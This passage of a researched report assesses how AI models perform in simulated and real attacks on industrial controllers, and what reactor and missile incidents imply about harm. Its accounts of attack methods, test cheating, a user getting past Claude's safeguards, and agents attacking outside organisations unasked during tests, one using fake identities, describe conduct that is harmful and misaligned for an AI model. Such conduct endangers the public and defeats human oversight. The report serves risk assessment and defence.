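Of the 98 runs that never obtained a reading, 96 involved two of the four PLCs. Zhou and colleagues ran 60 more attacks to see how much the unfamiliar protocols mattered, this time on PLCs simulated in software, all using one common protocol. All 60 reached a relevant value, and half sustained the harmful condition. An unusual protocol can therefore delay a model, but Zhou and colleagues warn owners not to rely on it for security. A better model may work out the protocol, or a person may give a weaker model the right software.

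In 22 of the 62 runs that stopped later, the agent never kept the process in the warning condition for even 5 seconds. In the other 40, it kept the process there for 5 seconds but couldn't hold the full harmful condition for 30 seconds. The PLC kept correcting the process, and its protective limits sometimes took effect.

The kind of process made a large difference here.

| Simulated process | Condition to hold for 30 seconds | Runs that changed a relevant value | Runs that held the condition |
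|---|---|---|---|
| One tank | More than 85% full | 34 of 60 | 25 |
| Heater | Above 130°C | 36 of 60 | 20 |
| Heated tank | More than 85% full and above 60°C | 34 of 60 | 19 |
| Four linked tanks | One tank more than 85% full, another between 45% and 60% | 33 of 60 | 11 |

In the four linked tanks, each pump feeds two tanks and the upper tanks drain into the lower ones, so the agent had to control several things at once. Many real processes have parts that are at least as closely connected.

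The overall success rate was 31.3%, but GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs (79%), while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 (19%). GPT 5.5 was also the only model to succeed at least once with every combination of PLC and process. An attacker would choose the strongest model available, so its success rate is more relevant than the average. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

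Luck explains little of the variation in results. If every run had had the average 31.3% chance of success, about 26 of the 80 combinations of model, PLC and process would have failed all three times, and two or three would have succeeded all three times. In fact, 42 failed all three times and 12 succeeded all three times. An attacker whose model fails against a particular PLC would therefore have less than a 31.3% chance of succeeding on another try, and would gain more from switching to a better model.

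Zhou and colleagues counted a refusal to carry out the attack as a failure, so a low score doesn't always mean a lack of skill. But most of the unsuccessful agents kept trying. On one of the two difficult PLCs, agents found the control service but then failed to get a reading in 48 runs, and in 40 of those they used all 100 actions.

### More readings and more success

Zhou and colleagues also tested the agents with more information about the process, including intermediate measurements and the state of the control loop. They compared 90 runs with this information to 90 matching runs without it, using the two easier PLCs and three of the processes. Among runs that changed a relevant value, the share that went on to sustain the harmful condition rose from 44.2% (38 of 86) to 64.0% (57 of 89) with the extra information. The agents found and read the PLC in every run, with or without it.

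This result supports separating permission to see a process from permission to change it. One-way gateways already enforce that separation for anyone outside the protected network.

Zhou and colleagues argue that attackers once needed detailed knowledge of their target before they began, and that a capable agent can now learn some of it during the attack. Stuxnet's attackers needed the plant's design documents. GPT 5.5 started without the PLC's program and, when it succeeded, typically reached the harmful condition in 38 actions. The argument is sound for a small process on which the agent can experiment freely, but a large plant has far more values to test, and a wrong guess can raise an alarm or stop the plant. The Triton intruders lost their access to the Saudi refinery after one such mistake.

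### Protections inside the controller under attack

Every protection in PLCBench ran in the same PLC that the agent was attacking. When the single tank was 90% full, the PLC stopped the inflow and opened the drain. The agents couldn't rewrite that rule, but the harmful condition began at 85%, so an agent could succeed by keeping the level between 85% and 90%. In the heated tank, the protection against a high level drained the water but did not adjust the heater. Sandia's simulated attacks on the Asherah reactor exposed a similar weakness, where pairs of commands that were harmless individually pushed the plant past a limit.

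Zhou and colleagues describe no separate safety system and did not evaluate how human operators would respond. The agents therefore faced only part of the fifth step, which is to defeat the protections and operators.

The "harmful condition" also fell short of actual harm. In the 4-metre water tank described earlier, 85% is a depth of 3.4 metres. At that level, the alarm at 3.2 metres would already have sounded, but the water would still be 10 centimetres below the float switch and none would have spilled. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess damage to equipment or effects on a whole plant.

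The results are more worrying for a site that relies on limits in the PLC and has no float switch or similar device. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, where the consequences justify it, owners install safety mechanisms that don't depend on values an intruder could change through the same controller.

### Cooling Tower and the office network in front of it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated attack called Cooling Tower that starts at an earlier stage than PLCBench. The agent has to get through ordinary IT systems before it can attack an industrial control system. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, the scenario has seven steps.

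In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the IT part, so the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed in the IT part.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The improvement came with a later version of the same model rather than a new product.

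AISI calls the networks in these simulations small and undefended, and says the attacker starts with initial access. Nobody monitors them for intruders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The two posts don't mention a separate safety system or an operator on the industrial side. Cooling Tower is therefore evidence that a model can cross a weak network to reach industrial equipment, but it shows little about what would happen when the plant's protections responded.

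As of 26 October 2026, none of AISI's listed posts announced a Cooling Tower result for a later model in its title or summary. In a July post, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Counting completed attempts can overstate a model's skill if some of them exploited a flaw in the test, which is a good reason to score models from independent records, as PLCBench does.

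Newer models would probably have much less trouble with the IT part. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December 2026 test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

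Zero Energy was easier than a real network in some ways. It had automatic protection on its computers but no human defence team, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes. A setup mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI considers the result a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

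Zero Energy has no industrial equipment. It is still relevant to a power station or refinery because an office network that stopped the best models in April may not stop those available in December.

### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating covers

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber skills. Mathrubhumi, an Indian newspaper, reports that OpenAI delayed public access and introduced new containment measures as a result.

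The rating concerns a model's ability to break into well-defended computers without step-by-step human guidance. A model could receive the rating without attacking a PLC or a safety controller.

Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including a widely used database system and mobile devices. GPT-5.6 Sol had missed them.

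Flaws in databases and phones would mainly help an intruder with the first two steps, entering the organisation's network and crossing to the control network. But the Triton intruders relied on a previously unknown flaw in the refinery's safety controllers, so a model's skill at finding flaws could also help with later steps if applied to industrial equipment.

### A robotic arm and a broken controller

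Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, tested models on a wider range of real equipment. Its laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory, with hundreds of devices, real PLCs, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reported that the models achieved all eight of the consultancy's attack objectives. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaking through the outer defences to acting inside the control zone. In another test, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it.

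The models started with the network's segment boundaries and some general directions, but no technical documents. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' ordinary commands, as a skilled engineer could have done. The main change was that they worked faster, completing in a single run what used to take several specialists days.

One model found that a single computer had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC the model had identified. From that computer, the model could have sent commands to all 14 devices while showing the operators false readings. This would have been a common-cause failure, and the false readings would have resembled the deception at Natanz.

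Some defences worked. Firewalls and divisions between parts of the network slowed the models or blocked particular actions, but the models often found another route. One PLC at first rejected a stop command. In another run, a local-control setting kept a model from starting a motor remotely, much as a key in the right position would have blocked the new program at the Saudi refinery.

A person had to approve each attempt to exploit a flaw and each action with a physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek report on the study. This makes little difference to the evidence on misuse, since a human attacker would give the approval. It matters more for an AI acting unasked, because the test doesn't show what the models would have done without approval.

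InfoCom calls the findings preliminary and says that Booz Allen did not name the two models it used, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. The consultancy also has a commercial reason to publicise the danger. Moving an arm under controlled conditions doesn't show that a model could injure someone with it. One model mapped the arm's protection zones and limits of movement, but neither account describes a test of whether it could defeat them.

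In a smaller experiment, researchers at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to help adapt an existing attack from one model of PLC to another, and accidentally destroyed some hardware. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), a machine-written summary, says the work still needed a lot of human guidance. The accident supports the view that attackers need spare equipment to practise on, as Stuxnet's developers did. It also shows that software can do permanent damage to a controller that operators couldn't fix just by restarting it.

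### Substations and attack plans

An electrical substation contains transformers and circuit breakers that connect parts of the power grid. Protective relays act as its safety system by monitoring the current and opening the breakers when they detect a fault. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 substation tasks. The models had to study configuration files in 30 tasks, analyse recorded network traffic in another 30, and interact with running devices in the other 21. All of the devices were simulated in software.

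The models were good at reading files but much less reliable with live devices. GPT-5.1, the strongest of the five, succeeded on about 96% of the file tasks and 60% of the live ones when it had only general-purpose tools. With ready-made tools for substation protocols, it succeeded on 98% of the live tasks. The other four models' success rates on those tasks rose from 26–48% to 57–83%. These figures come from the paper's results table, which implies higher averages than those given in its text.

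The tools' effect matches the result in PLCBench when every PLC used the same protocol. In both tests, much of the difficulty was in communicating with unfamiliar equipment, and a person could remove that difficulty by preparing the right software beforehand.

A few CritBench tasks came close to the fifth step by asking the model to change the setting at which a relay acts. Keppler and colleagues say that success was low on such high-impact tasks. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's 98%, so they may mainly mean the weaker models or runs without the special tools. Success meant only that a value had changed in a software device, with no simulated grid to black out and no second relay to open the breaker.

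In October 2026, the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial systems, such as water treatment and power distribution, and asked for ways to attack them. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced viable plans between 89.5% and 92.9% of the time. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best non-American model did so 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%.

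A plan that Frenos judged viable could still contain errors. The company said the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. Either error could make an attack fail. A plan that assumes access to the control network has skipped the second step, and one that leaves out the float switch on a water tank will not produce an overflow. Yeni Şafak gives no figure for plans without such errors, so the 90% can't be taken as the chance that an attack would work.

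Frenos also said that its study did not show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction. This caveat goes against the company's own interest, since it benefits when infrastructure owners worry about attacks. Frenos didn't name the models, so other researchers can't check the scores.

Yeni Şafak links the open-weight models' low scores to differences in safeguards, but the models may just be worse at planning. If so, the gap may not last. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Closing the gap would matter especially for misuse, because a company can't monitor or cut off a model that an attacker runs on their own computers.

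### How much of an attack each test covers

The table compares the tests using the six steps.

| Test | Starting point | Steps covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Inside a simulated company network | Moving through an office network, after part of step 1 | Control of the protected research systems |
| Cooling Tower | Initial access already gained | Step 2 and an attack on industrial controls | 3 completions in 10 attempts |
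| Booz Allen | Outside the laboratory's defences | Steps 1 to 4, with human approval | All eight objectives, including moving a robotic arm |
| CritBench | Files, recordings or access to software devices | Parts of steps 3 and 4, and some relay settings | Changed values in simulated devices |
| PLCBench | Network access to a real PLC | Steps 3 and 4, protections in the same PLC, and 30 seconds of step 6 | Abnormal simulated process in 75 of 240 runs |
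| Frenos | Information supplied by the company | Mainly planning | Plans, some with missing steps |

Together, the tests cover most of the steps an attacker would take to start from an office computer and make an industrial process run abnormally. Multiplying their success rates would not give a valid estimate of the chance of a complete attack, because the tests used different models, equipment and rules. But a plant with a weakly defended network, default passwords and no protection outside its PLCs should take the results seriously, because models have already exploited each of these weaknesses in a laboratory.

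The tests left out several of a reactor's defences. PLCBench gave its agents a network route to the controller, which a one-way gateway is meant to block at a reactor. None of the tests included a reactor protection system. Holding a tank at 85% for 30 seconds is also weak evidence that a model could keep a reactor's cooling off for hours.

No model attacked a weapon in these tests either, and a factory robot or a water tank has no close equivalent of a missile's arming switches and removable connectors. The tests also didn't examine whether a model could create a false target convincing enough for an air-defence crew to fire at.

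Researchers already have much of what they need to test the reactor claim better. They can connect real PLCs to the Asherah simulator, add a separate protection system and put trained operators at the displays. An agent would then have to keep the simulated core uncooled while the operators tried to stop it. AISI said in May that it was adding active cyber defences to its simulations, which would provide the missing defenders but still leave out a safety system.

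## AI in real intrusions: the Monterrey water utility and the agent incidents of 2026

In January 2026, an attacker who relied on Anthropic's model Claude for much of the technical work tried to get from a Mexican water utility's office network to its control equipment. The utility, Servicios de Agua y Drenaje de Monterrey, serves roughly five million people, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026). The attacker failed at the second of the six steps, which was crossing to the control network. Later in 2026, attackers used AI-written scripts against industrial controllers in the United States, and AI agents being tested attacked outside organisations they had not been told to attack.

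### The intrusion at Monterrey

The utility was one victim of a campaign against Mexican public bodies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the attacker's files, including long conversations with Claude, in publicly available data. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports Gambit's finding that the attacker stole 150 gigabytes, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and Gambit doesn't think a foreign government was involved.

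Gambit asked the industrial security company Dragos to examine the intrusion at the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered artefacts, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written. Claude planned the attack, wrote the tools and revised them when they failed. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and produced reports in Spanish.

The attackers were already inside the utility's office network when they told Claude to explore it. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports Gambit's finding that they broke into several of the campaign's victims by hand, so AI may not have carried out the break-in at the utility either.

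While exploring, Claude found a server that links the utility's industrial equipment to its office network and lets staff monitor and control it through a web page. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker had not asked Claude to look for control systems. Claude identified the server's purpose and recommended it as a priority target because of its importance to public infrastructure.

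A single password protected the web page. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated login attempts. They all failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system or learned anything about how the plant was running.

Accounts differ on how much of the attempt Claude directed. SecurityWeek reports that Claude recommended the password attack and directed both rounds. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) says the attacker told Claude to attack the server after Claude had pointed it out. Both could be true if the attacker accepted Claude's suggestion. Either way, a person chose the victim and started the intrusion, so this was misuse rather than an AI acting unasked.

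The right password might have taken the attacker past the second step. The way the utility had set up the server would then have determined what they could change. They would still have needed to work out which pumps and valves mattered, and then get past the plant's protections and staff.

### What Claude added

Claude's clearest contribution was speed. Dragos says Claude recognised the link to the control equipment within hours of getting access to the office network, and wrote tools in hours that would traditionally have taken days or weeks. The largest was a 17,000-line program. Another, for controlling the computers the attacker had broken into, went from a basic version to a polished one within two days. Dragos based these comparisons on its experience of human attackers, since nobody ran the same intrusion without AI. They are plausible, because models are good at writing and fixing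 ordinary code.

Speed leaves defenders less time to notice a break-in before someone tries to reach the control network. It doesn't help much against a good password. In Booz Allen's laboratory, models made a lot of progress with default passwords, but at Monterrey a list that included default passwords didn't work.

Claude also recognised industrial equipment for an attacker who had shown no meaningful knowledge of it. Dragos considers this the more important contribution, because far more criminals know how to break into office networks than know anything about control systems. A data thief who would once have ignored such a server may now learn what it is. However, the server ran a commercial product with published documentation, so a curious attacker could probably have identified it with a search engine. Claude's advantage was that it examined everything it found, including things the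 attacker had no reason to look up.

Claude contributed no new way of attacking industrial equipment. All 49 modules in its main program were based on publicly known methods for breaking into ordinary computers, and password guessing is a very old method.

Help Net Security goes further than this evidence allows. It argues that attacks on machinery have stayed rare because few attackers understand the machinery, and that a model able to recognise an industrial server supplies "exactly the ingredient" they have lacked. The first claim is convincing. In one of the site's examples from 2026, an intruder at an Israeli food producer changed valve settings so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the refrigeration compressors. That required some knowledge of refrigeration. By contrast, the developers of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, never finished the part that was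 supposed to change the chlorine level and water pressure.

Recognising a server helps an attacker cross to the control network, but knowing how to wreck a compressor requires understanding the process, which is the third step. At Monterrey, Claude showed only the first skill and never got far enough to need the second. In laboratories, models have shown some understanding of small simulated processes.

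Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, made a similar overstatement when he told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge". The Monterrey attacker lacked that knowledge and did no damage to the plant. The case shows only that such an attacker can now find the entry point to the control network.

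### Dragos's judgement

Dragos says public discussion has at times exaggerated the threat from autonomous AI. It has not seen attackers use AI that can break into infrastructure and disrupt it by itself, and it says current models don't give attackers new capabilities specific to industrial systems. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, similarly calls AI-enabled attacks "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated" in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*.

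Dragos sells industrial security. It launched an AI assistant for security analysts in June 2026, according to SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026), and the download page for Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* advertises its monitoring platform. Greater alarm would probably bring Dragos more customers, which makes its statement that nobody has yet seen autonomous disruption more credible.

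Dragos's advice deserves more caution. The company argues that utilities can no longer rely on prevention alone and need to watch for intruders inside their control networks, which is what its platform does. This may be good advice for a utility with weak passwords, but a preventive measure stopped the attacker at Monterrey.

Dragos can also report only on attacks that somebody has discovered. Gambit found this campaign because the attacker left their own files exposed, which a more careful attacker would not have done. The absence of known autonomous attacks on infrastructure is therefore weaker evidence about skilled states than about careless criminals.

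### How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

Anthropic confirmed that someone had misused Claude. A representative said the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. Claude had at first warned the user about malicious intent, and it objected when the user asked it to delete logs. The user kept trying until they got past the safeguards, though Claude still refused some requests during the campaign. Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, included ways to detect and disrupt such misuse.

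In February 2026, OpenAI said that the attacker had tried to use its models in ways that broke its rules and that its tools had refused. In May, it acknowledged that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. It added that such analysis also has legitimate uses and that it had banned the accounts. The two statements are compatible if the models refused to help with hacking but summarised stolen files. However, Gambit says that ChatGPT also advised the attacker on how to move through networks.

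Some of the bodies Gambit named as victims dispute its account. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and Jalisco's state government denied that anyone had broken into its systems. The Monterrey utility did not immediately comment. Gambit published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had an interest in publicity. But Dragos examined the files on the utility separately, and both AI companies accepted that the campaign had taken place.

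### Later attacks on industrial controllers

In August 2026, five US agencies warned of attacks that had gone further than the one at Monterrey. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) says that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, against PLCs at American sites. Some of the targeted PLC models are safety controllers, the kind of equipment that Triton attacked.

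The attackers looked for PLCs exposed to the internet, which makes the first two steps unnecessary. The scripts could read and change data in the PLCs, so the attackers had the means to begin the fourth step, issuing commands that matter. But PLCBench showed that changing a stored value doesn't always affect the process. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later.

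The list of most-targeted sectors includes energy, water and chemicals but not nuclear plants, which the US government counts as a separate sector. The agencies note that defence manufacturers also use these PLCs and could become targets. An intruder at one of these manufacturers might stop a production line but would not gain control of a launcher.

Hackers disrupted some American water systems that summer. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reports that they affected water pressure in some towns, where officials advised people to boil their water as a precaution. The type of device in the agencies' warning played a key role in those attacks, but this doesn't show that AI-written scripts changed the pressure.

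Sabin also relays a Telegraph report that Iranian-backed hackers broke into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. The shutdown did not affect the country's wider electricity supply, which suggests the plant was small, but its type was still unknown in late August.

Security specialists told Sabin that AI reduces the time and expertise attackers need, but that attackers still exploit old weaknesses. Dragos had said much the same about Monterrey. One of the specialists, Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks, said that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it successfully.

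Autonomous attacks have since become more common outside industry. In September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, with instructions of fewer than 100 characters each, according to Albeu's *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites with just a few instructions*. The successful attacks took about 23 hours each on average. Snorre Fagerland, the researcher who uncovered the campaign, estimated that it cost around $5,000 in total and $50 per break-in, which implies about a hundred break-ins.

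Symantec used a decoy computer to catch another agent during the summer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that the agent's operators had designed it to carry out up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The decoy did not run the agent's tools, so the capture shows what the operators intended but not how well the agent works.

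WaterISAC's claim of "not yet autonomous" is therefore out of date for attacks on websites, but Dragos's narrower judgement about infrastructure still fits the known cases. The hacker's agents attacked online shops and company sites, and the operators of the agent Symantec caught had designed it to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

### Agents that attacked outside systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs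 of a hacking exercise, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to push for its approval, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agents to attack these outsiders, so the incidents are better evidence than Monterrey that an AI might attack a plant unasked. But people had given them hacking tasks, and AISI concluded that its agents broke the limits to finish theirs. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters, and it isn't certain when the agents understood that their targets were real. An agent like these might attack a plant's controllers if that seemed to help it reach its goal, or disrupt them by accident, as even a network scan did to some US weapon systems. None of the outcomes described here included access to industrial or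 weapon controls. The evidence for this is good for AISI's tests, because AISI described its agents' targets in fair detail. It is weaker for the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered, because an ordinary company may have industrial equipment on its network.

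## How much harm a successful attack could do

The worst reactor accident in history killed about 30 people in its first months and may eventually kill tens of thousands through cancer. A conventional missile usually kills at most a few hundred people. An attack that completed all six steps would probably do harm on a similar scale. It could do much more if it melted down many reactors at once, hit a dam or chemical plant, or started a war, but each of these requires further assumptions.

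### Deaths from Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and caught fire, releasing large amounts of radioactive material for ten days. The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, counted 134 plant staff and emergency workers who developed acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a very high dose, according to the IAEA. The radiation killed 28 of them. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* puts all deaths in the first weeks at 31.

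By mid-2005, scientists had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to radiation from the Chernobyl accident, according to *Chernobyl* (2005), a news release from the World Health Organization and other UN bodies. Roughly 4,000 people developed thyroid cancer, including children who drank milk containing radioactive iodine and some adolescents, but almost 99% of them survived.

Most of the expected deaths are from other cancers. Nobody can count these deaths directly, because about a fifth of people die of cancer anyway and doctors can't tell which tumours the radiation caused. Researchers instead estimate the number by adding up everyone's doses and multiplying the total by an assumed risk per unit of dose. They measure each dose in sieverts and the total in person-sieverts, so if 1,000 people each receive 0.01 sieverts, the total is 10 person-sieverts.

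WHO's widely quoted figure of up to 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl covers only the 600,000 people with the highest doses. *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl* (UN News, 2006) reported a WHO figure of up to 9,000 for about 6 million people. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2006) extended the count to most of Europe and projected 16,000 deaths by 2065. *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* (Gronlund, 2011) included the rest of the northern hemisphere and estimated 27,000. Ian Fairlie, a radiation consultant, estimates 40,000.

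| Estimate | People counted | Total dose (person-sieverts) | Projected cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2005 | 600,000 clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the worst areas | 40,000 | Up to 4,000 |
| WHO, 2006 | About 6 million, including other contaminated areas | 84,000 | Up to 9,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues | 570 million people in Europe | 285,000 | 16,000 (6,700 to 38,000) |
| Gronlund | Northern hemisphere | 465,000 | 27,000 (12,000 to 57,000) |
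| Fairlie | Europe | 400,000 | 40,000 |

Each of the first three doses in the table is the number of people multiplied by their average dose. Europeans received only about 0.0005 sieverts each over 20 years, a fortieth of their dose from natural sources, but their total is large because there were so many of them.

The estimates also assume different risks per unit of radiation dose. Fairlie's uses 0.1 deaths per person-sievert, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear group, while Gronlund's uses 0.057. With her figure, his total dose would give about 23,000 deaths, slightly fewer than her own estimate. WHO's estimate of 4,000 deaths also works out at about 0.1 per person-sievert, so it is low only because it leaves out most of the people exposed.

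All these estimates assume that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Some scientists doubt this, and if very small doses are harmless, most of the deaths in the larger estimates should not be counted. According to a report published by the IAEA, nobody can reliably assess the number with any precision. In a 2009 book, Alexey Yablokov and two co-authors claim more than 230,000 deaths. Gronlund discounts this figure because it is hard to tell how they compiled their material, some of which doesn't follow normal scientific protocols. If risk is proportional to dose even at very small doses, a total between 16,000 and 40,000 deaths is reasonable.

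After the Chernobyl accident, the authorities moved 116,000 people immediately and more than 350,000 in all. WHO says the later moves did little to reduce exposure, and it calls the accident's effect on mental health its largest public health problem. Fallout contaminated more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe, though most of that land stayed in use. The three worst-affected countries took about 7,800 square kilometres of farmland out of production and stopped cutting timber on another 6,900. The estimated cost over two decades is hundreds of billions of dollars.

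### Fukushima and the deaths from evacuation

Three cores melted at Fukushima, but there were no reports of acute radiation effects among the public, according to findings by the UN radiation committee UNSCEAR, cited by Japan's Ministry of the Environment. UNSCEAR has found no later harm to residents that it can directly attribute to radiation, and it expects any future increase in cancer to be too small to detect (UN Information Service, 2021). Doctors found far more thyroid cancers in local children than expected, which the committee attributes to very sensitive screening. Kataoka, writing for a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power, calls the committee's assessment "unilateral" in *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*.

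An increase in cancer deaths may be too small to detect but still more than zero. Fukushima Prefecture had about 2 million people, of whom perhaps 400,000 would die of cancer even without the nuclear accident. A few hundred extra deaths over several decades would not show up in the statistics.

The Fukushima evacuation has clearly killed more people so far than the radiation has. About 160,000 people left their homes, and around 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during the hurried move or soon after it. Officials have since attributed more than 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to indirect effects of the disaster, such as interrupted medical care and the strain of displacement. Some of these people had lost their homes to the tsunami, so the reactors don't account for all of these deaths. False evidence of a meltdown could also kill people if it led officials to empty hospitals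 in a hurry.

Japan's government expects compensation, clean-up and dismantling the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant to cost more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Evacuation orders once covered about 12% of Fukushima prefecture and now cover about 2%.

### What a containment building changes

The Chernobyl reactor lacked the kind of containment building that surrounds most power reactors today. The explosion exposed the core to the air, and the fire carried radioactive material high into the atmosphere. At Three Mile Island, the containment held in most of the radioactive material. At Fukushima, the containments leaked after days without enough cooling, and the plant released very roughly a tenth to a fifth as much radioactive iodine and caesium as Chernobyl. The wind blew most of that out to sea, which might not happen at another plant.

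Even a containment building that eventually leaks gives people time to leave and some of the radioactive material time to decay. Half of the remaining radioactive iodine, which causes thyroid cancer, decays every eight days.

Steam and hydrogen from a melting core raise the pressure in the containment, so the containment needs cooling too. An attack that stopped all cooling for several hours might melt the core but leave the containment intact. The owner would lose the reactor, but few or no people might die. To cause a radioactive release like Fukushima's, the attacker would probably have to keep the cooling off for much longer.

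An attack that melted one modern reactor would therefore probably do less harm than Chernobyl did. It could still do more if the wind blew towards a large city, or if the plant's used fuel, which is often stored outside the containment, also caught fire.

### What missiles do

The number of people a missile kills depends more on what it hits than on the size of its warhead. On 14 January 2023, a Russian missile with a warhead of nearly a tonne hit a block of flats in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro and killed 46 people. In 2014, a missile with a warhead of about 70 kilograms brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board.

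Large salvos have killed fewer people per missile. On 29 December 2023, Russia fired 122 missiles and 36 drones at Ukraine, killing more than 50 people. Ukraine said it shot down 87 of the missiles. In June 2025, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel over 12 days and killed about 30 people. Israel intercepted most of the missiles, and people had warnings and shelters. People could be much less prepared for an unexpected launch from their own country's territory or from an ally.

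An intruder can fire only the missiles that crews have already loaded. A large American destroyer has up to 96 launch tubes and normally returns to port to refill them. Many air-defence missiles have a range of about 150 kilometres or less. Some cruise missiles can fly more than 1,500 kilometres, but armed forces have far fewer of these than bombs and shells. After the first unauthorised launch, crews would start cutting power and disconnecting the remaining missiles.

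If an intruder fired 4,000 missiles and each killed 46 people, as one did in Dnipro, 184,000 people would die. This estimate is very pessimistic, because most missiles in real salvos kill nobody.

The forum writer's claim that conventional weapons can destroy a city in a day has a precedent. In March 1945, American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed around 100,000 people in one night. They dropped roughly 1,600 tonnes of incendiary bombs on a city built largely of wood. Matching that weight would take more than 3,000 missiles with half-tonne warheads, so a few hijacked launchers couldn't deliver it. An AI that a government had put in charge of a whole air force might be able to, but it would still need people to load and refuel the aircraft.

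### Many reactors at once

The world has a little over 400 working power reactors, too few for the thousand simultaneous meltdowns that another forum writer imagines. Melting down even a few at once would require a weakness they share or the loss of something they all need.

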